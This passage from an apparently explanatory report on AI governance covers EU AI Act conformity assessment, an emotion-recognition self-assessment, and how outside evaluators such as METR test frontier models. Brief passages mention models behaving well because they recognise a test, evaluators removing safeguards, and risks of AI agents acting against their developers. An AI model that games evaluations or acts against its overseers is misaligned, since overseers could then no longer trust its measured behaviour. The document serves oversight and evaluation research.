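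The regulation also changed how assessors examine AI in products. Jacobs and colleagues had warned about the Commission's original proposal, which added an assessment of quality management but deleted the duty to examine the AI system's technical file. In sectors where the product law relies only on quality assurance, an assessor could then have approved a system without examining it. The adopted text avoids this by keeping the provisions under which a notified body examines the technical file and can run tests. It also requires assessment and surveillance of quality management. These protections do not extend to the hiring tools and credit scores under internal control.

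Late standards were one reason for the delay. The Commission requested them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. Parliament's research service reports that the two bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The Commission announced the first citation of a standard in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to the Spanish news report *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026). That standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management systems for AI providers. The others, including the one on accuracy and robustness, were still in development that month.

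A provider can therefore gain a presumption of conformity for how it organises its work, but not for how accurately its product performs. EN 18286 doesn't cover the Act's requirements for the AI system itself, so a provider of a biometric system such as emotion recognition could not use the standard to qualify for internal control. Unless the missing standards or equivalent specifications arrive by December 2027, the provider will need a notified body to assess the system.

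Notified bodies have little settled guidance of their own. VDE, a German certifier, describes a draft standard, prEN 18285, that would list the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements. The choice of evidence could greatly affect what passes, and outsiders have trouble following how such choices are made. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

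The new dates leave another gap, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies. A company could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell the unchanged version for years without any conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

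Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of providers. Someone who worries about untested systems and thinks the Act demands too little would also have reason to dislike a delay that leaves the requirements for most high-risk systems nearly unchanged.

### An emotion-recognition system certifies itself

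*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, January 2026) shows what a self-assessment can find. The researchers assessed the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam records a viewer's face and the film changes with the emotion the software detects. They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, with detailed questions on six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

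Nobody maintained the original software anymore, so the team rebuilt its neural network as a baseline. The network sorts faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. It classified 53.9% of the validation images correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing if the four emotions were equally common. This result looked acceptable in the documents, which were mainly accuracy figures and tables showing which emotions the network confused.

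Technical tests showed that the network's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely more than the 25% that an even split across the four emotions would give. The team also measured entropy, which shows how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The baseline's entropy was 1.38, just below the maximum for four answers, which is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386.

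The team also found that the images came with no information about the people in them, so nobody could compare the network's accuracy between groups. They used another program, FairFace, to estimate each person's race, gender and age. The estimates showed that most of the faces were white and that middle age groups dominated.

The team then built a larger network, added a third set of photographs, and trained it on altered copies that imitated poor lighting, blur and head coverings.

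| | Baseline | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women / men | Not measured | 69.8% / 66.2% |
| Accuracy for white / Asian / African-American people | Not measured | Nearly 70% / 67% / 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not measured | 45.6% |
| Accuracy on blurred images | Not measured | 54.9% |

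Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. The assessment helped them measure things that the documents had left out. But the results in the table are weaker evidence of a good system than they appear.

The baseline accuracy of 53.9% and the improved system's 68.2% are not directly comparable, because the team measured the baseline on validation images from two collections and the improved system on a test set that drew on a third. Some of the difference may come from easier photographs.

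The higher confidence isn't necessarily an improvement either. Confidence is useful when it matches how often a model is right. The baseline was right about twice as often as its confidence implied, so it was underconfident. If the 78.7% confidence covers the same predictions as the 68.2% accuracy, the improved system is overconfident by about ten points. A model that is always 100% certain would score best on both confidence and entropy, however often it was wrong. A calibration check would have been a better test.

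The fairness result depends on whom the team decided to count. Accuracy for people aged 70 and over was well below the 60% minimum that the team set for the whole system. The team disclosed this, but could not find more training photographs of older people and did not consider them the installation's main audience. They added that the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. This is defensible for an artwork, where a mistake only changes a film. But the maker of a hiring tool could use the same reasoning to exclude its weakest group, and under internal control no outsider would have to agree.

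The assessment also covered only two of the six dimensions. The team lacked time to assess others with a similar level of risk. All the accuracy figures measure agreement with labels on photographs, so they do not show whether the software detects what viewers feel.

Autischer and colleagues state that neither their exercise nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate amounts to legal compliance. Emotion recognition falls under point 1 of Annex III, so a company selling such a system under the Act's current standards would have to go to a notified body. It could not sell one for use in workplaces or schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

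### What counts as accurate enough

The 60% minimum raises a problem that outside assessors will also face. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no figure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) argues that providers must make four choices that involve values as well as statistics: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result to accept.

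The paper's example is an app that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with an advertised accuracy of 99.8%. The table compares two hypothetical apps with one that tells everybody they are healthy, assuming that 20 of 10,000 users have a melanoma.

| App | Melanomas missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no melanoma" | 20 | 0 | 99.8% |
| App A | 8 | 40 | 99.5% |
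| App B | 2 | 200 | 98.0% |

The useless app has the highest accuracy because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose instead that one missed melanoma is as bad as *w* false alarms. The total harm, measured in false alarms, is then 8*w* + 40 for App A and 2*w* + 200 for App B. App B is better if *w* is more than about 27, and App A is better if *w* is between about 3 and 27. The provider cannot determine *w* by testing, because it depends on how people weigh a late cancer diagnosis against unnecessary worry and biopsies.

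The choice of data also affects the result. The same useless app's accuracy would fall sharply in a skin clinic, where far more patients have melanoma. Whichever metric the provider uses, it also has to decide how many missed cancers are acceptable.

Assessors have similar freedom in judging robustness. In 2025, Henrik Nolte and colleagues found legal gaps that make the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity hard to put into practice. The emotion-recognition team had to decide which disturbances to test and how large a fall in accuracy to tolerate. They accepted 54.9% on blurred images because an installation's operators can control blur, but another assessor could reasonably have called that result a failure.

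Harmonised standards will probably settle only part of this. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard on accuracy and robustness to set out how providers should choose, measure and document metrics, while leaving the hardest value judgements to them. Some discretion is unavoidable, because a single number would make little sense across exam marking, credit scoring and cancer detection. The Act requires providers to justify their metrics in the technical file and to report accuracy for relevant groups. A notified body can challenge a poor justification before the product goes on sale, but the provider of a hiring tool would have to check its own.

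### Safety cases

A safety case sets out these judgements in a form that others can dispute. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Its writers start with a claim about safety, divide it into smaller claims, and support each with evidence. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Nuclear operators and railways use them too, and UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving vehicles, is built around one.

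For the discharge assistant, the main claim might be that no more than 20 in every 10,000 signed letters contain a wrong dose that came from the assistant. The hospital could support it with three smaller claims:

- The assistant puts a wrong dose in about 0.4% of its drafts. The evidence is the test of 1,000 drafts.
- Doctors miss about a quarter of these errors. The evidence is the exercise with 40 planted errors, of which they caught 30.
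- Both rates still hold. The evidence is the monitoring after release.

The first two rates give the earlier estimate of about 10 wrong doses in 10,000 letters, which is within the limit, but both come from small samples. Their 95% intervals extend to 1.02% for errors in drafts and about 41% for errors that doctors miss. If both true rates were that high, 42 letters in 10,000 would contain a wrong dose, twice the limit. A critic can now identify the weakest step, and the hospital knows that a larger exercise with doctors would be worth paying for.

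An assessor with a checklist could tick "accuracy tested" and "human oversight in place" without asking whether the two together make patients safe enough. But checklists are quick, two assessors will usually fill them in the same way, and a small company can complete one without hiring specialists. Safety cases take skill to write and even more to review.

People can also write a persuasive safety case for a dangerous system. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe. A reviewer therefore needs the time and independence to look for evidence against the claim that a system is safe.

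In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four ways developers could argue that an advanced AI system is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it from causing one, it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Each argument needs different evidence. For example, a developer who relies on a system's trustworthiness has to address the possibility that it behaved well because it recognised the test. A certificate for good management would not by itself support any of the four arguments, although it might give reviewers more confidence in the developer's records.

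### The case for certifying the process

Process certification has a strong practical defence. A vendor that updates 20 AI products every month releases 240 versions a year. No outside assessor could examine every version thoroughly, but one audit can cover the procedure they all go through. That procedure can also outlast any one model. If the discharge assistant's vendor replaces its language model, the old test results lose much of their value, but a rule that no version ships without a new dose test remains useful. Jacobs and colleagues give a further reason when they argue that one inspection cannot establish how a changing system will behave.

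Critics reply that buyers and the public take such a certificate as evidence that the product is safe. That assumption can be badly wrong, as it was with the breast implants made by the French company PIP. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality management system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

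The PIP case shows that an auditor who looks only at procedures depends heavily on the company's honesty. It doesn't show that process certification usually fails, because PIP deceived its auditors. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that, under the old rules, notified bodies had no general duty to inspect devices, examine business records or arrive unannounced unless they had evidence that something might be wrong. EU law now requires unannounced audits of makers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years, and auditors normally have to test samples of the product.

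AI assessors could adopt the same practice at fairly low cost, because they can test software without visiting a factory. An assessor could get the version of the discharge assistant that hospitals are using that week, run it on patient records the vendor has never seen, and compare its error rate with the one in the file. Annex VII allows a notified body to run additional tests during its periodic audits but doesn't require it to. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors don't have to run them either, so a hospital that wants this check has to put it in the contract.

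## Who tests frontier models, and with what access

A hospital can refuse to buy a discharge assistant until the vendor lets it run its own tests, but it has no such influence over the company that trained the underlying language model. The few companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, hold most of the evidence about how those models behave, so other testers depend largely on what the developers let them see.

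### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | Who picks the tests | Who pays | What the tester sees | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer, within its legal duties | The developer | Everything | The developer |
| Customer | The customer | The customer | Outputs, and whatever the vendor shares | The customer, unless its contract forbids it |
| Paid outside evaluator | The developer and the evaluator, by agreement | The developer | What the agreement allows | Whoever the agreement names |
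| Government body | The government body, within any agreement with the developer | Taxpayers | What the developer volunteers or the law compels | The government body, usually without trade secrets |

A model's developer knows the most about it and can fix faults before release. But the developer loses sales when a bad result delays a product, so outsiders have reason to want a second opinion. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that frontier developers largely control outside testing too, because they decide who gets access and on what terms. The researchers belong to organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, and would gain if lawmakers required more of it.

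Customers depend on developers for technical information and may not get it. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its own algorithmic system. When state auditors asked for it, the agency could not supply the data completely or on time.

An evaluator paid by the developer may hope for another contract. Anthropic has engaged the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture also runs a business helping companies adopt Anthropic's models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

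Operational independence is difficult even for an evaluator that takes no fee. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and credits to use their models. Without their help, it could study public models but not what happens inside the companies.

Government bodies choose tests in the public interest, at least in principle, and do not need developers' money. The UK AI Security Institute tests some models before release, but it relies on developers' cooperation. The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model through an interface or to its source code.

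### What each level of access can support

| Access | Claims it can support | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The finished product, as customers use it | The product can fail in a certain way, or fails at a measured rate on ordinary requests | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| The model with safeguards off and its reasoning visible | How much the model can help someone who tries hard to misuse it | How the developer uses the model internally |
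| The developer's unpublished risk reports | Whether the developer's conclusion follows from its stated evidence | Evidence that the developer left out |
| Internal data and interviews with staff | Whether the company's records support its claims about its research and safety practices | Records that the developer withholds |

Evaluators generally need more access to show that a model is safe than to show that it is dangerous, since one successful attack from an ordinary account is enough to prove danger. If the model refuses every request for help with a weapon, a researcher with only an ordinary account can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. Evaluators have to remove the safeguards to find out. They may also need to train the model further on examples of the task, since this can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Access to the model's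 internal activity helps them judge whether it recognised the test.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report. A reviewer who has both versions can tell the public whether the redacted passages matter, even if it can't reveal their content.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Reviewers could find these weaknesses by reading the argument and supporting material, but METR needed Anthropic's internal measurements to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models.

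### What the rules required in December 2026

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. The Act does not require developers to publish the results or hire an outside evaluator.

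The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories also send their safety framework and model reports to the AI Office, and publish summaries where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risks.

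California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, though they can comply by reporting that none did. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident.

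Illinois's SB 315 goes further, requiring independent annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the audits cover catastrophic risk, and auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law names no authority to approve auditors. An auditor can examine a risk assessment without running the model, so the law does not guarantee that outsiders will test models each year.

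In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). An executive order of 2 June had set the deadline. The framework invites developers to submit models before wide release and covers only hacking. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

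| Rule | Must the developer test? | Must it publish a testing policy? | Must an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | No | No, but the AI Office may test the model |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | In summary, where necessary | Yes, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | As its own framework promises | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As its own framework promises | Yes | No |
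| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | As its own framework promises | Yes | Yes, every year |
| White House framework (voluntary) | No | No | Only if the developer takes part |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act expose weak testing policies but do not necessarily strengthen them. A developer that publishes a vague framework is easier to criticise than one that publishes nothing, but a regulator will have trouble proving that the developer violated it.

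Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, none of which is law. Kalkar and colleagues describe the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, under which outside organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess the largest developers every six months. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, compares a revised version with two other proposals. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators could measure a risk but would have no legal limit to compare it with.

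### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which the team used mostly for data analysis.

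METR's access to Anthropic was unusually deep but limited. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try unreleased models. It worked from the company's records of how those models performed. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and capabilities.

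Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

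That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers gave 1.4. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may not extend to messier work. The evidence is therefore stronger for some acceleration than for a doubling.

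METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that someone who saw only the public models could interpret the data as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of newer internal models make a lasting acceleration seem more likely. An evaluator with access only to released models could not have seen this evidence until Anthropic released comparable ones.

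Readers cannot fully check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, including intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this information because it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

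METR could state its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered, which gives readers some protection. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and readers have to trust that this did not influence the assessment.

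The amount of secrecy depends partly on the question being studied. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that no redactions affected its conclusions except those noted in the text. Competitors probably have more to gain from learning how Anthropic speeds up its research than from learning about these risks.

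METR also reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report said about automated research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that in the confidential version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

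Anthropic's sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but readers could not tell how close to 2 the estimate was, or how uncertain. METR could make the comparison because it had both versions. This matters for governance because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

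Five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing does not prove that METR caused the decision.

Since 15 October, six METR staff have had wider access at Anthropic, with company equipment and office space. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), they can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), so METR may publish its conclusions without all of its evidence.

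### Licensed verifiers and a clearinghouse

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a proposed type of licensed body that would check whether an AI system meets stated requirements. In the design Kalkar and colleagues recommend, lawmakers would decide which systems need a check. The IVO would then record a plan that identifies the system's version, its intended use, and the methods and evidence needed for the check. If the developer refused access, an arbitrator would decide the dispute.

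The IVO tests the system, reports what passed, what failed and what it could not assess, and tests again after any repairs. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid result, so a developer could no longer expect a clean report after withholding unfavorable records. Under this rule, the check of computing power that Anthropic dropped would appear in the results as unresolved.

California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organisations apply for official status as independent verification organisations (IVOs), but no developer has to use one. Connecticut will select up to five IVOs for a pilot, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This encourages companies to volunteer, but also to prefer a lenient verifier.

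Suppose each of five evaluators has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a faulty model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that can try all five and publish only a pass has a 67% chance of getting one. If someone else assigns a single evaluator, the chance is 20%.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign auditors to audits. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards and collect fees from developers that opt in. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly. Developers would still fund the audits but would not choose their auditors, so auditors could not win work by pleasing the companies they audit.

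Because the fees are opt-in, a developer that expects a bad result can decline to participate. Congress could make participation a condition of selling to the government or releasing the largest models. Political pressure is harder to remove. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so it wants private auditors to do the testing. But a clearinghouse under government oversight could face the same pressure.

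Accreditation would also need a way to check whether evaluators are competent. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories. An accreditor could, for example, give candidates models with planted faults. An evaluator who found all ten planted faults might still miss up to 26% of similar ones (95% upper confidence bound). Bringing that bound below 5% would require a test with about 60 faults, all of which the evaluator found, and the faults would have to resemble those in real models.

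### Secrecy, scarce expertise and capture

Every additional evaluator with deep access is another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. To limit what a leak could reveal, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive to the researchers directly involved, who use code names for it.

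Redacting evidence protects secrets but makes an evaluator's mistakes harder to find. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the risk and the evaluators. She also wants companies to learn safety methods from one another's published evidence. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to stop competitors from learning how to accelerate. These two aims can both be met when evaluators are able to separate evidence about safeguards from evidence about faster training, but METR was assessing acceleration itself.

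Kalkar and colleagues propose tiers of disclosure. The developer and the body that licenses evaluators would receive the full record, and a regulator or court would also receive it if the developer had to correct something. The public would get a statement of the evaluation's scope, result and limitations. Officials could then check evidence that competitors should not see, but outside scientists could not, so the public would have to trust the officials as well as the evaluator.

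The shortage of evaluators is serious, but its size depends on what a law requires. METR spent about 27.5 person-weeks on one broad question at one company. If a law required answers to four such questions twice a year at each of eight developers, evaluators would need about 1,760 person-weeks a year, or 38 people each working 46 weeks. Governments and foundations could pay for that many people, but recruiting them is harder because the work requires rare skills and AI companies want to hire the same people.

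Kalkar and colleagues note that the current pool of testers is small and overlaps with developers' staff and contractors. People with similar training and friends may overlook the same risks even without financial ties. They recommend adding specialists from places where people use AI, such as hospitals, and members of affected communities. This would broaden the questions testers ask, but it would not supply enough people who can test a frontier model.

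Industry can also influence a system by defining what counts as a serious risk. Kalkar and colleagues criticise a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, under which the government could act only against an imminent catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They worry that an evaluation industry could grow around such risks and neglect common harms. A hospital, for example, would learn little about wrong doses from a test for biological weapons. But only a few organisations can test for catastrophic misuse, while hospitals can check many everyday failures themselves, so giving frontier evaluators a narrow task is defensible.

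Cotra raises a more basic problem with licensing organisations to verify developers' claims. Companies have not made claims about the risk of people losing control of AI that are precise enough for anyone to confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. In NIST's terms, a verifier would have no adequate specification to check against. Cotra proposes that outside investigators form their own hypotheses and gather evidence, as scientists do, while the field works towards common standards. Illinois's auditors will face the same difficulty in 2028 if developers' frameworks are still vague.

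## What is missed when a framework leaves testing out

The case for putting tests into AI governance frameworks rests on three premises:

1. Overseers need to know how a deployed system behaves.
2. Documents and well-run processes cannot by themselves establish how it behaves.
3. If a framework obliges no one to test, nobody establishes it.

If all three premises are true, a framework that does not require testing leaves deployed systems poorly overseen.

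Most frameworks permit most systems only if they meet certain conditions, such as being accurate or safe enough, and whoever enforces those conditions needs to know how the system behaves. Overseers can enforce some other rules without that knowledge. An inspector can enforce the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools without knowing how accurate the software is, and an overseer can check that a company has named a responsible manager without looking at the product.

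### Three ways to leave testing out

Suppose a health ministry's rules for products like the discharge assistant require a risk register, staff training and a named manager, but no test. A hospital could then comply fully without anyone measuring how often the drafts contain a wrong dose.

The ministry could instead require "regular testing" without naming the property to test or the result that counts as a failure. A vendor could then comply by measuring how fast the assistant writes. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that nobody can answer "How safe is safe enough?" until society has agreed on a limit on risk. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered similar to the risks of everyday life. Engineers can compare a risk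 estimate with a limit like that. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now choose their own limits, and want elected bodies and regulators to set them instead. Their argument draws on the history of safety engineering and strongly criticizes the AI industry.

Third, the ministry might require a test only before release, or only of the language model. The vendor could then submit the model's score on a medical exam, and nobody would have to examine the software that fetches the record, the doctors who sign the drafts, or any later update. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI avoids part of this problem by requiring suppliers to verify a system before release and again after a major model update.

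Adding a duty to test would help only where the rules don't already have one. A ministry that already demands "regular testing" needs to specify a criterion. One that tests only the model needs to test the product as well, and to repeat the test.

### What twenty jurisdictions require

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for such duties in places that host no frontier developer, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya, the UK, France, Germany and the European Union. They analysed 101 laws, guidance documents, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026.

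The team's counts depend on its coding rules. A passage counts as an evaluation or verification provision only if it directs an identified actor to measure something or check a claim, and specifies what to measure. A duty to hold an annual audit does not count if the text does not specify what auditors examine, so the mapping leaves out the vaguest rules. Each section of a document normally makes one record, so a high count may reflect long documents more than strong duties. The team excluded company pledges, court rulings, and anything on defence or national security. It also excluded rules that neither define general-purpose AI nor respond to its particular risks, so the figures do not cover AI regulation as a whole. If a completed search found nothing, the team recorded a "confirmed absence".

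| Evaluation and verification provisions | Number |
|---|---|
| All provisions found | 136 |
| Provisions that record self-assessment | 90 |
| Provisions that allow an independent third party | 30 |
| Provisions that set up institutions or programmes but require no evaluation | 23 |
| Provisions in binding law | 6 |
| Binding provisions that require an evaluation | 4 |
| Binding provisions that reach the model's developer | 2 |

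Some provisions offer a choice between self-assessment and a third party, so those two rows overlap. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision, but only about 4% of the provisions are binding. Two of the binding provisions apply to developers, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework law on AI. The other two are an evaluation that the EU's AI Office itself carries out on certain systems built on general-purpose models, and an audit of impact assessments for AI in Brazilian courts.

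The working paper contradicts itself in two places. Its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer, but its analysis counts one in South Korea. A summary table lists Taiwan as having evaluation provisions, but the text lists it with Peru, South Africa and Switzerland as having none. Neither error changes the main result that binding duties on developers are very rare in this sample.

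Even when a document names a test, it usually leaves out the benchmark, the threshold and the result that counts as a failure. Safety testing is the most common kind, with 21 provisions. Only four provisions concern whether people can stop or override a system, and two concern how much a model helps people do something they could not do before. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

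Leaving out testing also weakens bans. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions, and 56% of them do not specify how anyone would detect a breach. Most concern how people use a system, which an inspector can check by looking at the user. But 24 concern what a system can do, which requires testing. None of the 127 sets a capability level at which the ban takes effect.

The mapping is good evidence that these frameworks rarely legally require tests of general-purpose models. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because the team recorded what the documents require, not what companies and regulators do.

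### The evaluability gap

In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) describe more formally what an overseer lacks. They write Conf(D | E) for the confidence, between 0 and 1, that a decision D is justified given the evidence E. An organisation sets a threshold τ(D) in advance, higher for decisions that could hurt people, and acts only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. An "evaluability gap" exists when the evidence supports less confidence than the decision needs.

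Srivastava and Sah give the example of two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model, which is 94% accurate in both. Hospital A introduced it through a randomised rollout, so it can compare results with and without the model. It also records when doctors disagree with the model, watches for drift, and keeps records that outsiders can check. Hospital B let doctors use the model as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah conclude that Hospital A can defend deploying the model and Hospital B cannot. Hospital B did measure accuracy, so a framework that required only "a test" would treat the two hospitals alike.

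Srivastava and Sah list six properties that useful evidence needs. People must be able to observe the outcomes, attribute them to the system, and intervene by changing the system or switching it off. An independent party must be able to verify the evidence, stated confidence must match how often the judgements are right, and the evidence must still be current. They think existing standards, including NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, give little explicit treatment to the last two.

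Srivastava and Sah represent the aging of evidence with the formula Conf₀ × e^(−λ(t − t₀)), where Conf₀ is the confidence at the time of the test, t₀, and λ is the rate of decay. Suppose a hospital starts with a confidence of 0.95 and needs at least 0.80. If λ is 0.02 a month, it has to test again after about 8.6 months, and if λ is 0.1, after about 1.7 months. They describe the curve as illustrative and supply no measured value of λ. They also warn that real evidence often loses its value suddenly, for example when someone retrains the model.

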